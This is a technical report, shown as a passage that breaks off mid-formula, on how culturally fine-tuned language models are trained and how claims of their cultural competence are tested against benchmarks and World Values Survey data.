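# Measuring Cultural Competence of Language Models After Culturally Targeted Fine-Tuning

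## What cultural fine-tuning is and what its developers claim

Culturally targeted fine-tuning further trains an existing language model on data meant to fit it to one or more cultures. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment, and its predictions reflect the text it learned from, much of which is English. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's LLaMA-3-8B survey questions without naming any country, and its answers were closest to those of certain North American and European populations. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that a model can be fluent in many languages and still mishandle local norms.

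A developer can respond by writing the culture into the prompt, which is cheap, but a prompt only draws on what the model has already absorbed. For smaller cultures that may be very little. So a number of research groups have retrained models instead, and have reported that the retrained models are more culturally aligned, aware or competent. (Those three words do not mean the same thing, though papers often swap them freely.)

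### How fine-tuning works

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers first pre-train the model on a huge body of text, then usually train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Cultural fine-tuning generally starts from this conversational model and adjusts the weights again, using a far smaller dataset. In this report, "base model" means the model just before cultural fine-tuning, though elsewhere the term often means a model with no conversational training.

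The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies questions with example answers, and training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. If the example answer is "Strongly agree", the penalty is 2.3 when the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 0.22 when the probability is 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model towards the example answers, and if a question has only one, the model is pushed towards that answer however divided the real population may be.

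Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the base model as the reference point. The model therefore learns what to avoid as well as what to produce. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared learning from preferences with imitating good examples, testing how well each picked out good answers. Learning from preferences did much better where answers fall along a scale of quality, and about the same where an answer is simply right or wrong. Cultural appropriateness looks more like a scale of quality.

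In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. This method needs no example answers.

Changing every weight takes a lot of computing power, so many groups use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter is a pair of thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Xu and colleagues trained their models this way on a single graphics processor. Removing the adapter restores the base model, so evaluators can compare the model with and without fine-tuning.

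### Where the training data come from

Many of these projects use the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of representative samples of each country's population on religion, family, politics, trust and many other topics. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2020 and covered 57 countries. The survey appeals to people building training sets because respondents in different countries give different answers to the same questions.

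*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and much-reused method. It pairs 50 hand-picked WVS questions with each culture's answer. For example, the training answer to the statement that men make better political leaders than women is "Disagree" for English-speaking culture and "Strongly agree" for Arabic culture, which is represented only by Jordan and Iraq. Fifty questions are too few to train on, so GPT-4 rewrote each one in new sentence structures, a filter removed rewrites whose meaning had changed too much, and a second pass replaced words with synonyms. Five templates per question and two sentences per template give 500 new questions, each with the original survey answer.

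Fifty readers rated a sample of the rewrites for sameness of meaning, giving an average of 4.60 out of 5. Still, one of the paper's examples changes making one's parents proud to bringing "vanity" to them, and the survey respondents answered only the original question. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the resulting data, producing one model for each of nine cultures, at about $6 each, and a tenth for all of them together.

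*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on World Values Survey (WVS) data alone can make a model's answers for different cultures more alike and can interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding short scenarios about everyday norms to the training data made the adapted models more distinct from one another.

Simulated conversation is another way to add detail to the training data. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5 play people from different cultures. An English-speaking character called Lily discusses a survey question with a character from another culture, such as Abdul, who represents Arabic culture. The prompt gives Abdul the survey's answer and tells him to stay consistent with it, because without that instruction his opinions contradicted those of the people he represented. GPT-4 then extracts opinions about the target culture from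 the dialogue. Later steps remove opinions that are irrelevant or contradict the survey, then use clustering to remove near-duplicates. This left 41,000 training samples for eight culture-specific models. The survey determines the stance in these samples, but GPT-3.5 invents the reasons for it, and the process did not require Arab, Korean or Turkish people to confirm that they recognised those reasons.

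*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CLCA, a method that trains models on simulated everyday conversations rather than survey questions. GPT-4 adapts stock social scenes to different cultures, so that a bar in London becomes a teahouse in Suzhou and Anthony becomes Henrik or Kenji. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B play the characters, each with a private goal, and GPT-4 filters out poor conversations. The model generating the dialogue also labels the intent behind each turn and any relevant cultural expectation, such as showing humility to someone of higher status. Smaller models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, are then fine-tuned on both the dialogue and the intents using LoRA. Liu and colleagues warn that the generated material could carry stereotypes and caricatures.

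In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native Chinese, Arabic and Japanese speakers to rate model answers from 1 to 10. They then used the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question as a preference pair.

CultureSPA, developed by Xu and colleagues, uses LLaMA-3-8B to write about 13,000 new questions in the style of 260 World Values Survey questions. The model answers each question once with no culture mentioned and once for each of 18 countries. When naming a country changes the answer, the changed answer is added to the training set, which totals 62,127 examples. The method uses no outside information about any culture beyond the seed questions, so it can only bring out what the base model already contained, whether accurate or not.

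*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. It takes 62 WVS questions on which countries diverge and turns each country's dominant answer into a written norm. During training, GPT-4o-mini compares the model's answers with the relevant norms and gives +1 for support, −1 for contradiction and 0 for an unrelated or evasive answer. An answer that declines to take a side therefore earns less than one that states the majority view. *CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses another kind of feedback, training on synthetic critiques written in several languages.

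### How developers test the result

Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but someone has to read free-text answers. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge, a second language model that grades or compares the answers. Li and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro to judge CultureLLM against GPT-3.5 on a small test of 65 open questions. They avoided GPT-4 because it might favour answers from its own model family.

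Researchers use survey questions for testing models as well as training them. The tests usually include a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person of a given country, age, sex, education or outlook. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 real WVS respondents from each of five countries and wrote each respondent's details into the model's instructions. They then asked 44 survey questions per persona, for a total of 220,000 answers from each model tested. They chose not to compare CLCA with CultureLLM and similar methods, partly because those methods train on the WVS data that CLCA uses for testing.

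Other tests measure the general quality of the answers, which many researchers judge by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty (HHH). Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined an "aligned" assistant in 2021 as one that has all three properties.

- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks.
- An honest one gives accurate information and suitable levels of confidence, so that claims made with 80% confidence prove right 80% of the time. It is also honest about its own abilities.
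- A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) uses the words "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because they are memorable, and acknowledges that these aims conflict. It also states that what counts as harmful, and how harmful it is, will vary across people and cultures. This variation makes harmlessness an awkward measure for comparing cultures. The follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raises the concern that its techniques might align models only "on the surface", which applies equally to cultural training.

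### "The tuned model scores x% higher"

Developers of culturally fine-tuned models tend to report their results as percentage improvements. Li and colleagues report that CultureLLM beats GPT-3.5 by 8.1%, and Guo and colleagues report improvements of up to 29%. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that culturally fine-tuned models gain 4% to 6% on a joint score that combines the three HHH aims. Each figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

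CultureLLM's 8.1% gain comes from 59 test sets in nine languages, nearly all of which measure how well a model detects offensive language, hate speech, spam and similar content. Knowing Turkish norms better might well help a model recognise a Turkish insult. But Li and colleagues also observe that GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it could not judge a sentence without context, while the tuned model usually gave a clear answer. Some of the gain could come simply from giving clear answers more often.

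Gemini Pro rated CultureLLM's answers to open-ended questions above GPT-3.5's in eight of nine cultures, but no one from those cultures judged the answers. CulturePark tested its models with 24 people, who learned about a culture by talking either to a tuned model or to GPT-4 and then took a test. Those who used the tuned models came closer to the reference answers in all six cultures, but each model had only two learners per culture, so one fast learner could change a result.

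The baseline also affects what these results show. The 29% gain in *CARE* is a rise from 3.78 to 4.88 out of 10 on Chinese questions, for a Llama model that started low. The same training raised a Qwen model from 7.28 to 7.61, a gain of under 5%. The CulturePark comparison is between a tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is not its base model, so the tuned model's higher score does not isolate the effect of the training.

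Liu and colleagues made the cleaner comparison. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer as the real respondent 31.6% of the time before CLCA and 39.7% afterwards. When they trained the same model on mathematics problems instead, it reached 32.9%, so a small part of the improvement may come from any further training. CLCA did not help in every case. Qwen2.5 7B, tested in English, ended up very slightly further from the national answer patterns than before.

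Xu and colleagues raised LLaMA-3-8B's average cultural alignment score from 66.22 to 67.29 out of 100, while its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 79.30 to 77.94. Cultural alignment scores also fell for some countries. Kenya and Nigeria gained, as did the United States, which was already near the top. Ethiopia, which started well below the average, fell from 61.92 to 60.47.

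## Deciding what cultural competence means and which tests fit it

Developers report gains on tests of very different things, from spotting offensive language to matching survey answers. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Anyone checking a claim of cultural competence therefore has to define the term first, because the definition determines which tests count as evidence.

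### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) assign "cultural awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" to different levels. They found researchers using the terms interchangeably, sometimes within one paper.

- Cultural awareness concerns what the model knows. An aware model describes practices and norms accurately, invents no customs and does not lump distinct groups together.
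- Cultural sensitivity concerns how the model frames that knowledge in its first reply. A sensitive model acknowledges difference without ranking cultures or treating one of them as the normal case.
- Cultural competence concerns whether the model adapts as the conversation goes on. A competent model takes up new cues about the user and repairs its own earlier missteps.

The levels come from intercultural communication, the study of how people from different backgrounds deal with one another. In Milton Bennett's 1986 model, sensitivity develops in six stages: people deny cultural difference, defend their own culture as superior, play difference down, accept it, adapt to it, and finally integrate several perspectives into their own identity. Christopher Earley and Soon Ang's 2003 theory of cultural intelligence grew out of costly failures in overseas postings. It has four parts: motivation,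 knowledge, monitoring one's own interpretations, and behaviour. Darla Deardorff's 2006 model is a cycle in which attitudes, knowledge and skills lead to inner changes such as empathy, and then to effective and appropriate communication.

These frameworks describe people, who have motives and feelings. Nejadgholi and colleagues keep only the parts that can show up in text. They drop Earley and Ang's motivation and Deardorff's attitudes and inner changes, but keep Bennett's stages because each has a recognisable wording. For example, "people everywhere are basically the same" is denial, and "our way is more advanced" is defence. They sort what remains into three levels. Knowledge of customs becomes awareness, Bennett's stances become sensitivity, and the skills of monitoring and adjusting become competence. An evaluator can then test for a level without deciding whether a model has a worldview.

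Their running example is a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A reply shows awareness if it gets the facts right, such as that Japanese has honorific forms for addressing seniors. The same reply can still be insensitive. Nejadgholi and colleagues point out that "Japanese workplaces value formality" is accurate, but treating it as a universal rule ignores differences between regions, generations and companies, and risks stereotyping. A sensitive reply would describe formality as common but acknowledge that this colleague may be different.

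The first reply cannot show competence at this level. Suppose the user then adds that they and the recipient have been friends for years and that everyone at their start-up talks casually. A competent model would redraft the apology in a warmer register without being asked. A model that changes only the greeting of its stiff letter fails, however good its first answer was.

A second example concerns a school chatbot. A pupil asks why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment, then mentions belonging to a community that relies on herbal remedies and worries that modern medicine dismisses them. A competent model changes its tone and works from the pupil's point of view while staying accurate about medicine. These demands can conflict, which makes scoring harder than the definitions suggest.

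Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the scheme. The three older models come mostly from workplaces, education and postings abroad, so they describe an outsider learning to get along. But many users are insiders, like the user in the example, who comes from Japan and may well know more about Japanese apologies than the language model does.

### Rival definitions

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, think that testing for knowledge of particular cultures measures the wrong thing. They adapt a thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus knows nothing of life on land, but it learns the message patterns of two pairs of friends so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate the people at one end. Then a shipwreck strands a new pair, and the octopus has never overheard anything about their shared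 past.

The octopus could claim that the friend is not there, which amounts to refusing service. It could bluff with its old patterns, which resembles a language model making things up about a culture it barely knows. It could also alternate between listening and talking on a fixed schedule. Saha and colleagues liken fine-tuning on curated cultural data to this schedule and call it a stopgap, since there will always be another shipwreck. They would prefer an octopus that notices when a pattern is new, keeps the conversation going and learns quickly, an ability they call meta-cultural competence. For this, the model must capture how much customs vary, and the system must be able to signal when it lacks knowledge and ask questions.

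They also show how to measure the first requirement using entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty, where p is the probability of each possible answer. Roughly two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left. If a question about driving names no country, a well-informed model's entropy should be about 0.92, close to the maximum of 1 for two options. If the question names Kenya, the answer is "left" and the entropy should fall to 0. The score Δ is the entropy without a country minus the entropy with one, averaged over countries, so a positive Δ means that naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty on average.

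Saha and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions about everyday customs, asked first with no country and then for each of five countries. Naming the United States or India reduced the model's uncertainty on 48% of the questions, while naming Iran did so on only 24%. Accuracy ranked the countries differently, at 44% for Iran, China and India and 36% for the United States. The demonstration covers only one small model, and the method needs the model's probabilities, which closed models may not offer. Cultural fine-tuning that pushes a model towards one answer per question could raise its accuracy on the target culture while making it overconfident when no country is mentioned, and a quiz that always names the country would not detect this.

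Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CULTUREMINE*, doubt that there is a single ability to define. They reviewed more than 375 papers and found nine separate capabilities:

- translating text without losing cultural meaning
- predicting a population's survey answers
- behaving in line with a culture's values
- knowing about a culture from text
- knowing about a culture from images
- using language as members of a culture expect
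- avoiding culturally specific harm
- helping with education
- representing cultures computationally

Of the papers that try to improve a system, 82% work on exactly one capability, as do 94% of those that propose an evaluation method. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a gain in one capability may not carry over to another. On this view, the claim that a model is "more culturally competent" is incomplete unless the developer names the capability that improved.

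Other researchers ask for more than adaptation. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, include critical reflection on cultural assumptions and power in their definition. They used language models to label 15,934 papers about language models and found only 95 that studied cultural competence directly. All 95 dealt with cultural knowledge, and about 62% dealt with adaptive communication. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) adds that a model should be able to explain why people follow a custom as well as state what the custom is.

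Nejadgholi and colleagues rightly describe their work as complementary to that of Saha and colleagues. The three levels classify evidence about the cultures a test covers, while meta-cultural competence is a further claim about cultures outside the test and needs separate evidence.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Most tests define a culture by its country because the data are organized by country. This works well for national matters, such as which side of the road people drive on and the dates of public holidays, but much less well for manners, family life and belief.

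Saha and colleagues treat a culture as any combination of group traits and areas of life, so dog lovers from Albuquerque count as one. There are so many such groups that almost everyone, including people from well-documented countries, belongs to at least one that the training data barely cover. Culture also changes, so a fixed set of national answers goes out of date. Chakraborty and colleagues object that using labels such as nationality and language as stand-ins for culture can make a culture look uniform and reinforce stereotypes. They ask researchers to say which stand-in they used and why.

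A high score on a test with one correct answer per country doesn't show that a model can detect differences among users within a country. A model that gives every Indian user the most common Indian answer will score well on such a test, but it will be wrong for every user who differs.

### Fact questions

Fact questions test awareness, and *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the more careful sets. Contributors suggested ideas from their own experience of a culture, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with packets of tissues. An AI helper turned each idea into a question with four options, which the contributors could revise to make it harder for a model. Five people from the country or region then answered each question. Chiu and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least four agreed, leaving 1,696 questions covering 45 countries and regions. This rule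 makes the answers clear, but it also excludes customs on which people from the same place disagree.

The benchmark comes in two versions. In the easy one, the model picks one of four options. In the hard one, it judges each option true or false and must get all four right. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models tested on the hard version, scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one, compared with 92.4% for people. Those models are old now, but the gap between the versions is still relevant to test design. Chiu and colleagues tested a method that ignores the question and picks the option closest in meaning to the country's name. It scored 40.4% on the easy version, where random guessing gets 25%. A model can therefore earn points for associating chopsticks with China without knowing who uses them or when.

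Exposed guesswork accounts for only part of the drop from 89.6% to 61.4%, because getting four judgements right is also harder in itself. A model that judged 88.5% of single statements correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get all four right about 61% of the time. Evaluators should compare the tuned and base models on the same version and not read much into the difference between versions.

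Models also did badly on questions with more than one right answer. For example, people in China use spoons as well as chopsticks. Averaged over models, accuracy on the hard version was 49.6% for questions with one correct answer and 20.9% for those with several. People's scores on the two types of question differed by only 6.1 points.

BLEnD, which Myung and colleagues published in 2024, is far larger, with over 52,000 question-answer pairs in 13 languages. According to Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, the builders expanded the dataset by translating questions that native speakers had written about their own country and swapping in other countries' names. One result was a question about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people do not celebrate the holiday. Another question asks what young people in Spain usually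 drink at a nightclub, which has no single correct answer and invites a cliché.

Branco and colleagues object for a different reason to tests that ask about great paintings, novelists and Nobel laureates. The web covers these subjects so thoroughly that nearly every model has learned them, so the tests hardly distinguish a culturally specialised model from a general one. The researchers also object to naming the country in the question, since people rarely add "in Portugal" when they ask a chatbot something.

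Their alternative is a set of 327 questions about Portugal. Nine Portuguese-speaking undergraduates wrote candidate questions, and a separate team checked them. The rules were that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answer, the question should not name the country, and ideally ChatGPT should get it wrong. For comparison, the researchers made a Portuguese set of 232 questions using BLEnD's method. They then tested Gervásio, a version of Llama fine-tuned for Portuguese, against the Llama model it started from.

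| Model (70 billion parameters) | New test | New test, told to assume Portuguese culture | BLEnD-style test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (base) | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Gervásio (fine-tuned) | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% |

The new test separates the two models by 14 points and the BLEnD-style test by less than 2, which supports the critique. But when an instruction tells both models to assume Portuguese culture, the base model scores slightly higher, as the middle column shows. The 8-billion-parameter pair shows the same reversal. Fine-tuning seems to have taught Gervásio to assume Portugal, and there is no sign here that it added knowledge of Portugal. Assuming Portugal may benefit Portuguese users, but a developer should not report it as greater cultural knowledge.

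The two critiques of existing tests also conflict here. Branco and colleagues reward a model for assuming, without being told, that the user is Portuguese. Saha and colleagues would want the same model to recognise that the answer depends on the country. European Portuguese wording gives the model some grounds for its assumption, but the case for assuming any one country is much weaker when the question is in English, which is used worldwide. Many of the approved questions also cover school facts found in an encyclopaedia, such as the first king or the year of the republican revolution, so the new test relies more on encyclopaedic knowledge than its title suggests.

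### Judging whether conduct fits a norm

Knowing a custom is different from recognising a breach of it. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can recognise breaches, using about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. In one story, set in Egypt, Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. This is unacceptable according to the norm behind the story, because guests should leave a little food to show that the host provided plenty.

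GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories from etiquette norms in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on community interviews. The correct answer is "yes" if the conduct follows the norm, "no" if it breaks it and "neutral" if the norm does not apply. The model receives each story with one of three kinds of context: the specific rule, the country plus a general value such as respect for a host's effort, or the country alone. When given the specific rule, the best models in the original study scored below 82%, while two Indian graduate students scored 95.6%.

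Rao and colleagues call the ability "cultural adaptability" and present it as a step beyond knowledge. Among the three levels, this is awareness applied to a situation. The model gives one verdict in one turn, so the test cannot show whether the model would phrase the matter respectfully or adjust its answer when the user adds information.

The "neutral" answers are a serious problem. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark with seven newer models and asked what a "neutral" answer measures. The builders made neutral stories by pairing each one with a rule unrelated to the conduct in it. In one example, the rule is to dress neatly and avoid old clothes, while the story is about greeting a host and thanking her before leaving. A model can work out that the rule does not apply if it sees the rule, but not if it sees only a country's name,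 because the story is neutral only in relation to that rule. In the corrected release, even the country is unrelated to the story, which came from Austrian material but is paired with Peru in the prompt.

That design explains why the seven models correctly identified an average of 47.0% of the neutral stories when given the rule, but only 4.8% when given just the country. With just the country, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified none of them. It answered about 94% of the other stories correctly, but its overall score was only 65.3% because neutral stories make up 30.5% of the set.

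Singh and colleagues therefore split the task in two. In one test, the model judges whether the rule applies to the conduct. In the other, it answers only yes or no on stories where a rule does apply. They score both tests with Youden's J, which is the share of positive cases correctly identified plus the share of negative cases correctly identified, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1.

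| Average over seven models | Specific rule shown | Only the country shown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule apply? | 0.629 | 0.045 |
| Does the conduct fit the norm? | 0.876 | 0.534 |

Given only a country's name, the models could still judge conduct fairly well but had almost no ability to judge relevance. The single NormAd score combines the two abilities, and rewording the prompt does not fix this. When the rule was present, adding a clause that explained what "neither" means raised the share of neutral stories identified from 47% to 80%, but accuracy on the yes and no stories fell from 92% to 79%. A clause that only permitted the answer, without defining it, brought the share to 66%. These differences are much larger than the gains that most cultural fine-tuning papers report.

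Splitting the task creates a problem for small models, which many groups fine-tune. When shown the rule, the five small models were on average 38 percentage points more likely to say it did not apply if the story broke it. They were partly judging whether the story was wrong when the question was whether the rule was relevant. The two frontier models showed almost none of this confusion. Anyone using the split test on a small tuned model should report this gap next to the score.

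A change in how often a model answers "neutral" could also be mistaken for cultural learning. Fine-tuning that makes a model answer "neutral" less often, as CultureLLM's seems to have done, would lower its score on neutral stories even if its grasp of etiquette improved.

### Conversations that only hint at a norm

Real users seldom state their culture or say how closely they follow its customs. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around that fact, and it uses health advice as its case study. It covers Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese cultures, with ten personas (invented users) for each.

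The norms come from Mosaica, a knowledge base that specialists compile through interviews with communities. Each norm rests on one or more values. In the Afghan profile, for example, hesitating to question a health adviser rests on respect for authority and politeness. The researchers randomly decide whether a persona holds each value, scoring +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, then average the scores of the values behind each norm. The persona follows the norm if the average is positive and avoids it if the average is negative. If the average is zero, the persona is neutral and the benchmark does not score that norm. Two Afghan personas can therefore want different things, which answers much of the objection to treating a country as one culture.

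GPT-5.2 then writes 18 earlier conversations for each persona. A filter removes statements such as "I am from Afghanistan" but leaves hints, such as a greeting or a mention of halal food. The model under test receives these conversations followed by one of 52 real questions from health forums, making 3,120 cases. GPT-5.2 also writes a checklist of what a suitable answer should do for that persona and marks the answer against it. Two human annotators checked 50 of the answers. They agreed with each other 74% of the time and with GPT-5.2 64% and 62% of the time, so a small difference between two models' scores is weak evidence that one is better.

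The test covered five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3.5 397B. When the models were given the conversations, their answers suited the persona's norms only 20% to 29% of the time. They scored much higher when the persona avoided a norm than when the persona followed it. GPT-5.2's results show why the higher scores don't necessarily reflect skill.

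| Input to GPT-5.2 | Suitable when the persona avoids a norm | Suitable when the persona follows a norm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health question alone | 47.3% | 3.5% | 24.8% |
| The question and 18 earlier conversations | 51.7% | 6.5% | 28.7% |
| The persona's norms, spelled out | 50.9% | 22.2% | 36.1% |

In the top row, the model has no information about the persona, yet it still gives a suitable answer 47.3% of the time when the persona avoids a norm. For example, ordinary Western-style advice, addressed to the individual patient, already suits a persona who does not want male relatives involved in medical decisions. The 18 conversations add only 4.4 points. Varadarajan and colleagues call this rate "stereotype resistance", but they also conclude that models score well on it mainly because their default answers contain few cultural markers. A fair score for adaptation would be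 the improvement over the top row, and by that measure the hints helped GPT-5.2 about equally little for both kinds of persona.

In the bottom row, where the norms are spelled out, GPT-5.2 still accommodated a persona who follows them only 22.2% of the time, so failing to pick up hints explains just part of the problem. Spelling out the norms also made some models worse at accommodating personas who avoid them. DeepSeek-R1's rate for norm-following personas rose from 4.4% to 23.7%, but its rate for norm-avoiding personas fell from 46.0% to 27.7%. Cultural fine-tuning could plausibly have the same effect, producing a model that serves traditional users better but stereotypes everyone else, and an overall average could hide this.

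To guard against that, the benchmark also has a competence score, the harmonic mean of the two rates, which stays low if either rate is low. Afghan personas averaged 8.8% on it, which isn't comparable with the 20% to 29% above because the scales differ. The five models' competence scores with conversations, over all six cultures together, also average 8.8%. Better evidence that Afghan personas fared badly is that both of their underlying rates were low, whereas Māori personas had a notably high rate for avoided norms.

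Some of the norms are odd things to reward. One Afghan norm is a diet high in sugar and carbohydrates with little water, and another is agreeing to a treatment plan out of politeness with no intention of following it. A good health adviser would notice both and would not accommodate either without commenting on it. As with the pupil asking about herbal remedies, an answer can suit the user without being good advice, and a checklist of cultural preferences covers only whether it suits the user.

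CCBench also falls slightly short of measuring competence as Nejadgholi and colleagues define it. All the hints come before the model's scored answer, so the test shows whether a model uses what it has already seen, but not whether it repairs a reply that has just gone wrong. To test that, the user has to reveal something after the first answer, such as a religious constraint or a local practice, and the evaluator has to check whether the model uses it in the next answer without further prompting.

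### Matching the test to the claim

Sensitivity has fewer ready-made tests than awareness. Nejadgholi and colleagues point to SHADES, which covers stereotypes in many languages, and MC-SIGNS, which tests whether a model can identify gestures that are offensive in a given culture. A model can label a gesture correctly and still write condescendingly about the people who use it, so an evaluator also needs free-text replies and readers who can judge their framing. Closeness to survey answers measures cultural alignment, and a high score on it does not establish any of the three levels.

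| Claim about the tuned model | Level | Suitable test | Unsuitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows more about a culture | Awareness | New fact questions with a true-or-false judgement on every option, both with and without the country's name | Four-option questions alone |
| It can tell whether conduct fits a norm | Awareness, applied to a situation | NormAd-style stories with separate scores for relevance and conduct | A single NormAd score with only the country shown |
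| It discusses a culture respectfully | Sensitivity | Free-text first replies that intercultural experts rate for framing | Multiple-choice questions |
| It adapts to the user | Competence | Conversations that reveal a new cue after the first reply, with a no-cue run for comparison | Fact questions, or success with norm-avoiding personas alone |
| It copes with unfamiliar cultures | Meta-cultural competence, as Saha and colleagues define it | Cultures absent from the fine-tuning data, and a check that the model is less sure when no country is named | Questions about the cultures in the fine-tuning data |

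## Comparing a model's answers with human surveys

An evaluator who measures cultural alignment with a survey must make several choices, some of which greatly change the result.

### From survey questions to a set of model answers

The evaluator first picks the questions and the reference population. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses a single World Values Survey question, which asks respondents how important God is in their life on a scale from 1 to 10. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose it because countries differ so much on it. In China, 52% of respondents answered 1, while in the United States, 39% answered 10. They avoided questions about abortion and homosexuality, which models are more likely to refuse. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses 101 questions and leaves out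 those that make little sense for a model, such as how healthy the respondent feels.

Surveys don't always include the population that researchers need. Poland did not take part in the latest wave of the survey, so Czolgowski and Iyasele had to compare a Polish model's answers with those of Slovaks.

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) used persona prompts that described each respondent by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They built 303 Egyptian personas and 303 American ones that matched them on everything except region. The more detail a persona includes, the fewer real respondents there are to compare it with. Czolgowski and Iyasele started with 72 combinations of country, sex, age and education, and dropped nine that had fewer than ten respondents. Sampling error in the human data was still large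 for the smaller groups that remained. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and under 0.05 for groups of more than 300.

The prompt can also frame the task differently. Wedgwood and colleagues told the model that the user came from a given country, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The table gives the average distance between the model's answers and the national survey answers, so lower is better.

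| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is from the country | 0.336 | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.309 | 0.297 |
| Predict such a person's answer | 0.270 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.283 |

Changing the frame reduced GPT-5.4's distance by up to 0.066 without any training, while Claude's hardly changed. The frames also test different things, since prediction draws on what the model knows about a population, which is closer to awareness, while role play tests imitation. Gemini gave a usable answer only 79% of the time when asked to predict, so its figure leaves out about a fifth of the questions.

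When the evaluator collects answers, the same question can produce different ones, because a model normally picks its words at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary, and at zero the model always takes the most probable word. Libovický (2026) found in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* that this choice can reverse the conclusion. He compared a small Mistral model with American respondents using the mean squared difference between average answers, with every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 when the model always took the most probable word. Between real populations, it ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). With random sampling, the model was therefore about as close to Americans as another Western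 country, but without it the model was much further from them than any country in the comparison. Libovický needed about 100 samples for a stable result, while most of the earlier studies he lists used between one and ten.

A model's answer distribution is the share of its sampled answers that fall on each option. Another approach is to ask the model to state the percentages directly, as *ChronoCulture* (2026) does. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier research in which stated percentages came closer to the human ones than repeated sampling did. Models could often describe how a group was divided but could not reproduce that division when answering one at a time. Using one approach for the base model and the other for the tuned model changes the test, so the two results are not directly comparable.

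### Three ways to score the match

**Exact-match accuracy** is the share of cases in which the model, given a respondent's persona, picks the same option as the respondent.

**Partial credit** gives a model part of a point when its answer is close to the respondent's on an ordered scale. With K options, each answer scores 1 − |model's answer − respondent's answer| / (K − 1). On a four-point scale, an answer one step from the respondent's scores two-thirds of a point. AlKhamissi and colleagues use this rule for ordered questions and exact matching for the rest.

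**The Wasserstein distance** compares the two distributions as wholes. Let F(k) be the share of answers at option k or below. Then

W = Σ |F_model(k) − F_human(k)| / (K − 1),

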